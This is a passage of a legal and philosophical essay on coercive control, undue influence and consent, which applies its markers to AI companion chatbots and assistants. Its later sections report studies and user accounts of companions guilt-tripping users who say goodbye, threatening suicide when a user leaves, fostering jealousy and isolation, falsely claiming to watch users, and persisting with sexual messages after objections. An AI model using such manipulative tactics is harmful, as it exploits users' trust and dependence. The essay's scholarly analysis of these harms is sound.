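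They borrow a test from another philosopher, Gideon Yaffe, who imagined a ship's captain throwing his cargo overboard, either to keep the ship from sinking in a storm or because pirates have threatened him. The pressure could be equally strong in both cases. But the storm would be the same whatever he did, while the pirates want a particular result and would presumably try something else if he resisted.

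Someone who changes his approach after every refusal has taken over the other person's decision only if he also has the power to make refusal ineffective. A persistent suitor tries something else when a woman says no, and a conscientious therapist does the same when a patient who fears dogs refuses to approach one. But the woman can stop answering the suitor's letters, and the patient can cancel his next appointment.

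Obstructed exit is therefore the essential marker, and isolation and dependence are the usual ways of obstructing it. The wrongful pressure model also requires that the victim feel the pressure, while the enforcement approach does not. But Galoob and Sheley would give her a criminal defence only if the coercer had actually gained control of her decision. If G.M. had wanted to buy the drugs anyway, she would have no defence. Similarly, Joel's position would improve if Mara had planned to give him the flat before he took over her money.

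For the woman who left, the question is what would have happened if she had refused at the time. Her present contentment is weak evidence of that. Her partner's reactions the few times she did refuse would be much stronger evidence, and a court could ask about them without disputing her feelings.

Galoob and Sheley concede that a looser pressure model that counted implied threats and a wider range of experiences might support the same defence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call coercion. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that the word has no settled legal meaning and that lawyers could manage without it. He points to an Oregon statute that covered anyone who "compels or induces" another person by making them afraid, and asks how reasonable the fear must be and how likely and serious the harm must be. Replacing "coercion" with "power" does not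 answer these questions, which are easier to answer about a particular marker, such as whether Mara could get at her money without Joel's permission.

### A tainted history

An agreement might also be defective because of how it came about, even if the person is competent and could refuse. Two cases suggest this. In *Huguenin v Baseley*, Lord Eldon asked how the intention was produced. In *R v C*, jurors could use a man's abuse of his stepdaughter when she was a child to explain her apparent consent as an adult.

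This fits Mara's case better than the loss of capacity or alternatives does, because everything suspicious about her agreement lies in how it came about. But every wish has a history. The newly engaged woman wants to marry because of a year of letters, and the pupil loves the piano because of his teacher. We therefore need a way to tell which histories taint an agreement.

This explanation requires both repeated conduct and an effect on the victim, because the history must have produced the agreement. Small steps often show how it did so, but they cannot identify a bad history on their own, because the therapist used them too. Isolation from other sources of advice is the marker that best separates a tainted history from an ordinary one. The therapist's patient went home each week to a family who could tell him that the treatment was ridiculous, while Joel was affectionate when Mara cancelled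 on her friends.

A court must also know how people at the time would have understood the behaviour. In *Coercion, Consent, and Time*, Dempsey (2021) considers how to judge sexual misconduct that happened long ago. The law professor Eric Miller, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, describes her use of "Baby, It's Cold Outside", a 1940s duet in which a man urges a woman to stay the night. Modern listeners may hear him wearing down an unwilling guest. Dempsey suggests that, when law and custom condemned sex outside marriage, the two may have been conspiring to get round the rules, with the woman's protests as part of the pretence. Miller accepts that the predatory reading is sometimes correct.

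The example helps in judging courtship because the same persistence can be pressure in one setting and a shared pretence in another. A historical explanation therefore has to include the customs of the time as well as what the man did.

Dempsey also separates three claims that people accused of old misconduct tend to confuse. A man may claim that his behaviour was acceptable then, which denies that he did wrong; that everyone wrongly believed it was acceptable, which is an excuse; or that it happened too long ago for anyone to hold him to account. The custom of goodnight kisses at Taylor's school, for example, might excuse a colleague's kiss on the forehead, but it would not show that a girl of 14 had freely agreed to sex.

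Dempsey's points about delay matter for people who leave and only later see what happened to them. Miller reports that Dempsey discusses laches, a doctrine under which someone who waits too long can lose a claim, and considers victims who reasonably did not recognise the wrong at the time. Miller adds that others recognise it but lack the money, friends or reputation to act. Neither point applies to the woman who left and has no complaint, because she has had time and resources and still sees nothing wrong.

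On the historical explanation, her departure does not repair the earlier agreements, but it does make any new agreement more trustworthy. If she gave her former partner money now, after living independently for several years, a court would have little reason to interfere. But if her past influences can discredit everything she says about the relationship, no amount of time will make her opinion her own. Anyone who accepts the historical explanation therefore needs to say when those influences stop discrediting her, and the most sensible point is after she has lived independently outside the relationship.

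### A wrongdoer who relies on the agreement

The remaining explanation concerns the influencer's right to rely on the agreement. Ferzan starts with two meanings of "coercion" distinguished by another legal scholar, Mitchell Berman. The word sometimes means that a person's choice was not voluntary, and sometimes that another person acted wrongly in pressing her. Ferzan thinks commentators confused the two when they argued in 2018 about whether a famous actor who had repeatedly pressed his date for sex had committed assault or was just boorish. The man's behaviour could have been wrong even if the woman's choice was voluntary.

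Ferzan goes further. Courts of equity have long held that nobody may profit from his own wrong. She argues that a person who wrongly procures consent likewise cannot rely on it, even if the consent was free enough to count as voluntary. Her argument therefore doesn't require showing any defect in the victim's state of mind.

Undue influence works much like this. Mara would find it harder to get the flat back if Joel sold it to a buyer who knew nothing of its history, even though her original decision was no freer. The idea that Joel, in particular, should not keep what he got from her explains this much better than her incapacity or lack of alternatives does.

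Criminal cases with more than one wrongdoer are harder to explain in this way. Philosophers usually discuss coercion between two people. In Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024), for example, a thug threatens to beat a man up unless he pays. But Bajaj and Tomlin point out in *Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) that the person who coerces and the person who receives the consent are not always the same. In Adalat's case, other men had groomed K. Ferzan's principle would bar them from relying on her agreement, but it would bar Adalat only if it also covered people who knew, or should have known, how another man's conduct had affected her. The Supreme Court's treatment of the lender in *Waller-Edwards* follows that pattern.

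The principle also depends on a separate account of what makes procuring consent wrong. The suitor and the therapist can rely on consent because they did nothing wrong, but the principle doesn't itself explain why their conduct was acceptable. If any wrong were enough to stop a man relying on consent, a suitor who exaggerated his salary might be guilty of a sexual offence. Ferzan urges caution about criminalisation. One answer is to match the consequence to the wrong, so that misconduct which would justify returning a house need not justify a prison sentence.

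The essential markers are the influencer's advantage, his knowledge that he is doing wrong, and enough effect on the victim to show that his conduct obtained the agreement. A relationship of trust matters because misusing one is the most common way to act wrongly without threatening or lying. The English law of undue influence differs in one respect, because it does not require the recipient to have known that he was doing wrong.

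When the woman who left endorses her past, she can choose not to hold her partner's conduct against him, though this does not make the conduct any better. Her forgiveness is enough to end a civil case, but it does not bind a prosecutor.

A prosecutor in England also could not base a rape charge on Ferzan's principle, because the offence requires proof that the complainant did not consent. Canada's rule on abuse of trust is much closer to that principle.

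No single explanation accounts for all of these laws. The removal of alternatives best explains why Gray's victim, who believed she would die without him, was not free to refuse. Undue influence rests mainly on tainted history and on the rule against profiting from one's own wrong. The age limits need a separate justification, because they apply even when the defendant's knowledge is the only one of the nine markers present.

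### Whether disregarding agreement denies the victim's agency

Mara says she knew what she was doing. A court that disregards her agreement seems to treat her as someone whose decisions do not count, roughly as Joel has for two years. Survivors who have begun to make their own decisions again may find this especially hard to hear.

In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa (2024) take the objection seriously. They imagine Lily, a 15-year-old who is enthusiastic about her relationship with a 22-year-old man and arranges for him to visit when her parents are away. They also imagine a 20-year-old student whose professor, a married man in his forties, notices her infatuation and cultivates it with personal messages and innuendo until she kisses him. Rees and Ichikawa believe that Lily and the student both consent, and that both men still commit serious sexual wrongs.

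Many people would say that a woman or girl could not really consent because of her age or the man's power over her. According to Rees and Ichikawa, this view forces her into an unfair choice. She can either insist that she made her own decision and give up the idea that he wronged her, or accept that he wronged her and think of herself as having been incapable of deciding, which they call "agential demotion". They also doubt that people quite mean it when they say a student cannot consent to sex with her professor, since sex without consent is rape and few of these people want the professor prosecuted for rape.

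Rees and Ichikawa's solution is to condemn the man's conduct without disputing the woman's consent. Much existing law already allows this. They note that the Canadian age-of-consent provision rules out consent as a defence without declaring a 15-year-old incapable of giving it. Section 9 of the English Act has the same effect. Section 76 does not mention consent. A judge can also set aside Mara's gift while accepting that she fully understood it.

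The new English offence of raping a child under 16 complicates this. Lily's consent is irrelevant to the offence, but a conviction will be for rape, which most people take to mean sex without consent. Some girls in her position may be relieved to hear it called rape, and others may feel that the court has contradicted them.

Rees and Ichikawa also answer the woman who still endorses the relationship. They think a person is usually better placed than anyone else to know that she is being mistreated, and whether she is consenting. She has no such advantage in judging that she is *not* being mistreated. They compare this with being alive, since someone who believes she is alive is right, but someone who believes she is dead has no special authority. Abusers often try to stop their victims recognising abuse, and a teenager who longs to be an adult may not want to recognise it.

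On this view, Taylor's complainant was a good authority on whether she had said yes and meant it, but not on whether the defendant had wronged her. That is an attractive way to treat her evidence, but the rape charge ruled it out because the jury could convict only by finding that she had not consented. Rees and Ichikawa accept that people can be mistaken about their own consent, so they need not think the verdict was wrong. Still, their argument suggests that a charge with no consent element would have been fairer to her, had one been available.

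Laws that condemn the abuser's conduct are better at avoiding insult to the victim than at avoiding interference in her life. Lily may be glad that nobody calls her incompetent, but she still loses her boyfriend if the police arrest him. A defender of the age limit has to argue that protecting girls of 15 justifies that loss, which is much harder to argue for an adult like Mara. Undue influence interferes least, because Mara decides whether to claim the flat.

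## Which markers appear in long relationships with AI systems

Millions of people use companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, and others take personal problems to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Several of the nine markers appear in these relationships, but the strength of the evidence varies. Some comes from users' own accounts, and some from testers who posed as users and recorded the replies. Researchers need experiments to show that a chatbot's messages caused an effect, and they have run only a few. None of these studies followed the same users for two years, the time Joel took with Mara.

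### Trust and dependence

People rely on chatbots for advice, comfort and sometimes help getting through the day. About half the users of Replika, a popular companion app, have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research that the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) attributes to Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School.

The largest study of dependence in real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, a general assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They had access that outsiders lack, but their employer had an interest in the results.

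The ratings ran from none to severe on several scales. On the dependency scale, habitual checking counted as mild, distress when the chatbot was unavailable as moderate, and being unable to get through the day without it as severe. Other scales covered emotional attachment and "authority projection", in which the user treats the chatbot's judgement as better than her own. When people rated a sample of the same material, the AI model came within one level of their rating more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model could rate every mild case as moderate and still meet it.

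Scales like these could help a court find trust or dependence in a conversation record, but they cannot show whether the trust was misplaced. Sharma and colleagues point out that patients are right to treat doctors as authorities. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues similarly argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) that what counts as good conduct depends on the role the system fills. Declining to discuss a user's loneliness may be right for a chatbot that tutors maths but wrong for one that provides a mental health service.

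The comparison with Joel is also imperfect, because the person Mara trusted was also the one who got the flat. A user may trust her AI companion completely while knowing almost nothing about the company that runs it and takes her money.

### Repetition and persuasion

Repeated conduct is the easiest marker to find, because a conversation record shows how often messages were exchanged and who started each conversation. Separating the company's conduct from the user's is harder. A woman who opens an app forty times a day has acted repeatedly herself, and the company is responsible only for what it did to bring her back.

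In 2026, the SciencesPo law clinic DIGILAW Clinique and the European consumer organisation BEUC reported on six weeks of tests of three services. In sessions of about half an hour, their testers posed as a man who wanted a girlfriend on Replika, a woman asking about relationship violence on Character.AI, and a minor on Snapchat's My AI. Replika gave daily rewards for returning and awarded points for every message, with more for longer ones. Character.AI sent reminder emails when the user had been inactive for a while. My AI did much less to draw the user in, although Snapchat pinned it to the top of the user's chat list, as if it were a friend. The testers used a different persona on each service, which may explain some of these differences.

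Even one conversation can change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuading someone in a short exchange does not show that a system could control them for years. A canvasser needs one decision from a stranger, who can regret it the next day and refuse next time. Joel's influence came less from argument than from Mara's fear of losing his affection.

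To study influence over years, researchers need to link one person's conversations across that time. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations. They therefore could not distinguish a user who asked once whether to cancel on a friend from one who asked every Friday, though the company that runs the chatbot could.

### Isolation

AI companions sometimes produce messages that set the user against other people. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. All had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 also shared extracts from their chats.

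When one woman's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her AI companion told her that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her, and that it would stay by her side even if others did not understand her. Another woman began calling her human boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion responded to him so jealously. When she visited his city, her phone showed notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

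Other messages are harder to classify. When a woman told her companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it replied that this might be good for her, but that she would always have her companion until then. That could be support for her plan or a reason to put it off. In the Character.AI test, a character presented as a therapist suggested seeking help from others but offered itself as an adequate source of support. It also promised to keep the conversations secret, despite signs of serious harm. The test shows what the service could produce for a tester, but not how many real users stayed silent because of such replies.

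Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships, at least for some groups. They also cite research in which companions reduced loneliness. Both findings can be true of the same person, because someone who feels less lonely may have less reason to ring her friends. Mara was content after her friends stopped inviting her.

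A court could search a conversation record for messages in which the chatbot disparaged a user's friends, or compare how often she mentioned them in the first month and the twentieth. Neither would prove that the chatbot had isolated her. People who are already lonely have more reason to download a companion, and a user may stop mentioning her friends because she no longer wants to talk about them. A companion's jealousy also differs from Joel's. His hurt feelings were real enough for Mara to feel responsible for them, and her friends could see that he did not want them around. A companion's jealousy is only text on a screen, although the woman who renamed her boyfriend changed her behaviour because of it.

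### Monitoring and regulation of daily choices

In *Sands*, the defendant had to install an app on his partner's phone to read her messages. The user of an AI companion types her plans, fears and quarrels into the system herself, and the company may keep them. Most of this is closer to keeping a diary than to being under surveillance, because she chooses what to disclose. It becomes more like Joel's conduct if the system uses the information to direct her.

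Sharma and colleagues found a group of conversations in which users called the chatbot "Master" or "owner", wanted it to discipline them, and asked its permission for basic decisions about their daily routines, relationships, physical safety and money. In another group, users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. They often sent the messages almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one.

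The women in Stark's cases followed rules because they knew what would happen if they broke them. A user who asks a chatbot to command her can ignore its commands, and some of these conversations may be erotic games. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to give up authority and that this need not harm them. A record of the conversations could show who first proposed a rule, whether the user ever broke it and how the chatbot's messages changed when she did.

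Some rules came from the companion rather than the user. When one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees told her companion that she was going to a party, it replied that she should change her dress because it would attract attention. She had chosen a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel she didn't know. The companion's possessiveness may therefore have been faithful to the character. That would not make the message easier to live with, but it would mean the example tells us little about companions in general.

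Chatbots can also falsely claim to be watching the user. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied complaints about Replika in Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023. Some reviewers said the chatbot had claimed to see them through the camera or to have recorded a video of them. The researchers thought the chatbot had probably made this up. A false claim could still change how someone behaves at home, as a dummy security camera does.

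### Small steps

Testers have seen gradual escalation. In the Replika test, the chatbot was in its free "friend" setting but moved into the role of girlfriend, proposing dates and inventing shared hotel stays. At first it tried to talk the tester out of violent fantasies, but over the following weeks it became more involved in them and eventually made suggestions. When he told it, in a romantic conversation, that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings.

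Users report similar changes in romantic intensity. A chatbot wrote one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees an essay on a topic they had been discussing, and ended it by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked if she was willing, and she agreed. But the user often leads these changes. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs and found that most groups of these conversations escalated, and that users usually sought out the distortion and built on it.

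Groomers tend to move slowly, since sexual advances within a few messages would alarm most children and their parents. Many complaints about AI systems describe a faster approach. Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 reviews, removed very short and very long ones, and used software to pick out 35,105 negative ones. An AI model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800. In 79 of the 800, about 10 per cent, the reviewer complained that the sexual behaviour started unusually early. One had received a prompt to view blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message.

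In 177 of the 800 complaints (22 per cent), reviewers also described sexual messages that continued after they had objected. Some had chosen a setting such as "brother" to avoid this. Sexual harassment complaints never exceeded 3 per cent of any month's reviews, and reviewers are not a representative sample of users. More importantly, a study of complaints cannot detect successful cultivation, because a user whom the app had led by small steps into something she now enjoyed would have no reason to complain.

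Conversation records can show this marker better than the evidence usually available about a couple. An investigator could rate the intimacy of the messages week by week and see which side took each new step. The record would not show a plan, and there may not have been one. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest, as hypotheses for others to test, that harmful traits could come from training material that contains them or from a company's decision to optimise for engagement.

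### Leaving

Companies have a commercial reason to keep users talking, and a user who says goodbye is telling the system that they are about to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People did in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two other sets. They did so in more than half of the longest conversations.

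The researchers then tested six of the most popular companion apps. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The companion answered 37 per cent of 1,200 such farewells with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something she would miss. The users were simulated, although the paper's summary calls these "real farewells". The test does show that the tactics appear after only four exchanges, too few to form a relationship.

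De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, which provide the clearest evidence that a chatbot's conduct changes users' behaviour. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the user said goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to intend to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may prolong a conversation by a few minutes but lose the customer. Because the experiments measured engagement only at the end of a conversation, they do not show that these tactics prolong relationships.

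Leaving a companion for good can be harder. The woman whose companion had criticised her dress tried to end the relationship, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person but was frightened anyway, and she told Chen and Hiniker that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A third wanted to leave a service called Kindroid but went back because the companions' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

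The first two of those users did leave, and 6 of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study. De Freitas and colleagues also say that companion apps lose many of their users over the long run. Most people who want to stop using a companion evidently can, although these figures do not show how many left easily.

Guilt may keep some of the others from leaving. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about how his companion would manage without him and whether the company would erase it. A human relationship may end when someone moves away or dies, while a companion can continue for as long as the company keeps it running. Knox and colleagues argue that this lack of a natural ending may make people feel they owe the companion endless care.

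An exit is obstructed when leaving would bring serious harm or danger. Guilt and sadness do not ordinarily amount to that, and a chatbot cannot physically follow a user who leaves, so the marker is weak or absent in most of these accounts. It could become stronger if a person relied on a system for her bills, medical appointments or job and no longer knew how to manage without it. An investigator could search the record for attempts to leave and read the system's replies, but would need evidence from the person's life to know what harm leaving would have caused her.

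### Who gains and who knows

Any financial advantage goes to the company rather than the chatbot. In 93 of the 800 Replika complaints (12 per cent), reviewers described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. The testers found voice messages, selfies and "secret messages" behind Replika's paywall, and saw more prompts to subscribe when the conversation became emotional or sexual. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had arguments in which her AI boyfriend blocked her. She used up her free daily messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

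Payment alone is weak evidence of exploitation, since therapists and piano teachers charge too. A user with autism told Chen and Hiniker that his companion was worth the 40 dollars because its stories about having an autistic childhood helped his mental health. The stories were false, and he presumably knew that. The order of events is better evidence than the price. If a system repeatedly shows affection, withdraws it and then presents a bill, the company's payment records and the conversation record together will show the pattern.

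Knowledge is the marker that fits a chatbot least well. Jurors can infer what Joel knew from what he saw and how he responded, but nobody has established that a chatbot knows anything in the sense the law requires. The marker fits the company better, because the company can compare versions of its chatbot across thousands of users, see which version keeps them talking and read the complaints.

A company may also unintentionally reward harmful conduct, because companies often train chatbots partly on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier reply. A company's claim that it did not know its training could have this effect is much weaker once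 its own researchers have published such findings. To establish what the company knew, an investigator would need its internal tests and messages as well as conversation records.

### The company's power to change the companion

The company that runs an AI companion can rewrite its personality overnight. Nobody could do that to Joel, although he might become colder or kinder over two years. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) argues that this makes the relationship different in kind from one between two people, because a third party controls one side of it.

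In February 2023, Luka removed sexual role-play from its Replika chatbots. People who had spent months or years with their companions described them as cold and distant, or as someone else entirely. Character.AI tightened its content filters in 2023 and 2024, and characters began refusing subjects that users had discussed with them for months. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter users and approve of harmful ideas. The company admitted the mistake and reversed the change within days. Users could not prevent any of these changes by talking to the chatbot.

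Outsiders influence human partners too. An employer can make a man tired and short-tempered, and a therapist can change how he treats his wife. Lange replies to this objection that such influence is partial and that the man can resist it. A provider can determine how the companion responds, change its responses without its consent or resistance, and end its existence. No outsider has all three powers over a human partner. Users can often choose a companion's name and character, but only within limits that the provider sets and can change.

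Lange draws three consequences from this. The companion's messages invite commitment, but nobody inside the relationship can owe the user anything in return. Her feelings depend on a company that does not have to answer to her within the relationship. If a change hurts her, the companion cannot explain or make amends for a decision someone else made. Lange concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to design a product that encourages the expectations of a personal relationship while the provider keeps this power. The argument is strongest against companies that advertise a friend who will always be there, and weaker for an assistant whose provider says plainly that the service will change and whose users treat it as a service.

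A company's power to change its chatbot can also protect people. Complaints of sexual harassment fell significantly after Luka restricted sexual features, though other users grieved the loss of those features. A company can remove a manipulative behavior from every copy of its chatbot in a day, while no court could remove such behavior from Joel. This power can help or harm users depending on how the company uses it, so it does not fit neatly under any of the nine markers.

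Changes to an AI system create a difficulty for consent. If Mara gave her flat to Joel, she at least knew whom she was giving it to. A user who gives a companion access to her photographs, or an assistant access to her bank account, may be dealing with a very different system under the same name a month later. Even if the user's original agreement was free and informed, it may tell us little about whether she would agree now.

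### Benefit and harm to users

Many users say their companions help them, and an investigator who looked only for the nine markers would miss this. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees felt lonely on a journey and sent her companion a photograph of where she was. It recommended a real restaurant nearby and claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew the story was invented but said she no longer felt alone. Knox and colleagues list other possible benefits, including help for autistic adolescents and better relationships with other people.

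The evidence of harm is mixed. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC describe lawsuits in the United States in which families allege that Character.AI cut teenagers off from other people and contributed to their suicides. These allegations are grave, but they do not prove that the chatbot caused a death. The interviews and reviews show that particular messages frightened, disgusted or distressed some users, but not how those users would have fared without the app.

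Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had already come to harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found evidence that a user had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases had acted on them in the real world. In 0.018 per cent, they found evidence that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 1.5 million conversations, these rates amount to roughly 720 and 270 conversations. The researchers found no case in which a user's moral judgement had demonstrably departed from their own values.

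These are probably underestimates, as the researchers say, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. Like the English coercive control offence, the method also depends partly on the affected person noticing that something is wrong. A contented Mara would express no regret, so her conversations would count as harmless.

Risk was more common than detected harm, particularly where people discussed their private lives. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Risk was also more common when users were more dependent, attached, deferential or vulnerable. The researchers measured these things at the same time, so it is unclear whether chatbots made some users dependent or dependent people asked riskier questions. In a separate set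 of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

### Mara and the assistant

Suppose Mara never meets Joel. She has the same job, savings, friends and flat, and money still makes her anxious. She starts using an AI assistant to draw up a budget, and within a month she is talking to it every day. It reminds her about bills and then prepares payments for her to approve. After a year she approves them without reading them. The assistant writes warmly and tells her how much calmer she seems now that she has stopped worrying about money.

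She also talks to it in the evenings and sometimes stays in to do so, although it never criticises her friends. After two years, the assistant suggests that she let it pay bills, move her savings and buy services, including a more expensive version of itself, without asking her each time. The terms are clear and accurate. She understands them, agrees and says she is content.

| Marker | Joel | The assistant |
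|---|---|---|
| Trust or dependence | Present | Present, because she relies on it for her finances |
| Repeated conduct | Present | Present, though she starts many of the conversations |
| Isolation | Present | Weak, since she goes out less but nothing in its messages discourages her |
| Monitoring and regulation | Present | Monitoring of her spending is present, but it sets no rules for the rest of her life |
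| Small steps | Present | Present, from a budget to standing permission |
| Obstructed exit | Uncertain, because she stopped asking for her cards | Weak, if she can cancel the permission and still manage her accounts |
| Advantage to the influencer | Present, as he gained a flat | Present but smaller, as the company gains subscriptions |
| Knowledge | Uncertain | Uncertain for the company and doubtful for the assistant |
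| Effect on Mara | She has stopped making many of her own decisions and is content | She has stopped making financial decisions and is content |

The assistant shows several of the same markers as Joel, but so does a good accountant. Many people would be better off if a reliable system paid their bills, and Sharma and colleagues would not consider it harmful that Mara is out of practice at budgeting unless this stopped her from acting on her values. Her permission is also much easier to reverse than the transfer of a flat, unless the assistant has already spent her savings.

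Her agreement would look worse if the company had trained the assistant to praise her whenever she left a decision to it, having found that praised users bought more services. It would also look worse if, after she gave permission, the company updated the assistant to favour products that earn the company commission, because she had not agreed to let the changed assistant spend her money.

The assistant's record may show how it responded to any refusal from Mara, whereas nobody knows how Joel would have reacted to one. If she had turned down standing permission six times, and the assistant had answered each refusal with a sadder or more flattering request, the record would show how the company's product wore her down. If the assistant had suggested it once and she had accepted after a week's thought, her permission would look much more like an ordinary direct debit.

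## Who would answer for an AI system's influence, and what the remedy would be

If Joel had pressed Mara for her flat until she gave in, a court could hold him responsible. She could not sue an AI assistant that had worn her down with sad or flattering messages, because English law does not treat software as a person. She would have to bring her claim against the company that provided it, or against anyone who had used it against her.

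### The company and the person using its chatbot

*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) examines how English law applies to chatbots that contribute to violence against women and girls. It calls abuse "chatbot-enabled" when a person uses a chatbot to harm someone else, and "chatbot-driven" when the chatbot produces abusive messages with little prompting from the user.

Chatbot-enabled abuse has a human offender, so the existing offences fit it fairly well. If Joel had set up Mara's assistant to turn down her friends' invitations and send him a list of her purchases, section 76 would apply to him as if he had done these things himself. McGlynn and colleagues describe the conviction of an American stalker who created chatbots that impersonated a woman and invited strangers to her home.

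The company behind the chatbot could be guilty only as an accessory, which means it knowingly helped or encouraged the crime. When investigators tested xAI's chatbot Grok by asking how to stalk a former partner, it gave step-by-step advice that included spyware and a cheap drone. A company that learns of such a test knows that its product can help stalkers, but a prosecutor would still struggle to show that the company knew about any particular stalker.

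In chatbot-driven abuse, there is no human offender for the company to help, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company itself committed the offence. Companies can commit many English crimes, but section 76 requires the defendant and the victim to be personally connected, and the only connection that might apply here is an intimate personal relationship. McGlynn and colleagues think a court would be unlikely to describe a relationship with a chatbot that way, and that doing so might be inappropriate. Even if a court did, the user's intimate relationship would be with the chatbot, not with the company on trial. Mara's case would be weaker still, because her assistant was a financial helper she also talked to in the evenings.

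The prosecution would also have to identify someone with a guilty mind. As McGlynn and colleagues described the law in March 2026, a company is generally guilty of such an offence only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" committed it. Directors don't write a chatbot's messages, and the harm may come from many people's decisions about training, testing and engagement, even if none of them committed a crime. The rule also makes large companies harder to convict than small ones, because their senior managers are further from daily decisions.

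Employers are sometimes criminally liable for what their staff do, but this would not help the prosecution either. The chatbot would first have to commit the offence, and it makes little sense to ask what a machine intended or ought to have known.

McGlynn and colleagues therefore propose a new offence of dangerous deployment. A company or person would commit it by releasing a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harmful output, such as messages that risk causing users serious physical or psychological harm. Like dangerous driving, the offence would punish creating a risk, so the prosecution would not need to prove a personal connection or dispute what the user had agreed to. The offence would suit a companion chatbot whose messages encourage self-harm, but it would suit Mara's assistant badly, because a jury would have to accept that coming to rely on software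 to manage one's money is a serious psychological harm.

### What a company ought to know

The "ought to have known" test in section 76 depends on what a reasonable person with the same information would have realised. Legislators could apply the same test to chatbot providers in a new offence or civil rule. It might be demanding, because a provider may hold a complete record of how its system responded to a user.

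It is unclear, however, when a company has information in this sense. A company could protect itself by never looking if only the messages an employee has read count, but if everything on its servers counts, it would be expected to know about millions of conversations that no human has seen. A sensible middle position would hold it responsible for what reasonable checks would have revealed. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to screen and rate conversations, which suggests that such checks are practical.

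A company cannot escape liability simply because a computer sent the messages. British Gas sent a former customer a series of threatening letters, apparently because of a computer fault. The Court of Appeal held that it could be liable under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which has a similar test of what the defendant knew or ought to have known. But those letters were plainly threatening, while each message that keeps a user attached to a chatbot may be friendly. A company would see the problem only by looking at the pattern, as a court would with Joel.

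Holding companies responsible for what they would have found by checking carries two risks. A company worried about liability might search more of its users' private conversations, or delete records that would help users prove a claim. Both risks are smaller if courts start with the company's own experiments and the complaints it has received.

Suppose the company's tests showed that sad replies made users more likely to grant standing permission. A reasonable person who had seen the results would know that the replies changed people's decisions. But section 76 defines a serious effect as fear of violence or serious distress, and the tests would not show that anyone was frightened or distressed. The company could therefore know how to get Mara's agreement without knowing of any effect that section 76 covers.

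### Civil claims in England

Mara could also bring a civil claim, which would need less proof. The table adds undue influence to several claims that McGlynn and colleagues discuss.

| Claim against the provider | What might help a user | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | It covers repeated conduct, including automated messages | She must prove that the company knew or ought to have known that its conduct was harassment |
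| Negligence | It does not require an intention to harm her | English courts have not yet established that providers owe users a duty of care, and distress or dependency may not count as a psychiatric illness |
| Product liability | She need not prove that the company was at fault | The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears to cover only physical products, such as a toy with a chatbot inside |
| Data protection | If the company relies on her consent to use her data, that consent must be free, specific and informed | The claim concerns the use of her data, not everything else she agreed to |
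| Undue influence | A court can set aside what she agreed to | The court would have to treat her trust in the assistant as trust in the company |

The data protection claim addresses cultivated agreement most directly. The High Court found that gambling companies had broken data protection law by using a customer's data to encourage him to gamble more. It required especially clear proof of consent where using someone's data weakens his autonomy and also "proceeds from compromised autonomy of the very same nature". A man who struggles to stop gambling may accept the marketing for the same reason it harms him. If higher courts agree with this reasoning, a user could argue that she let an AI companion use her secrets only because it had already made her dependent on it.

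### Lawsuits in the United States

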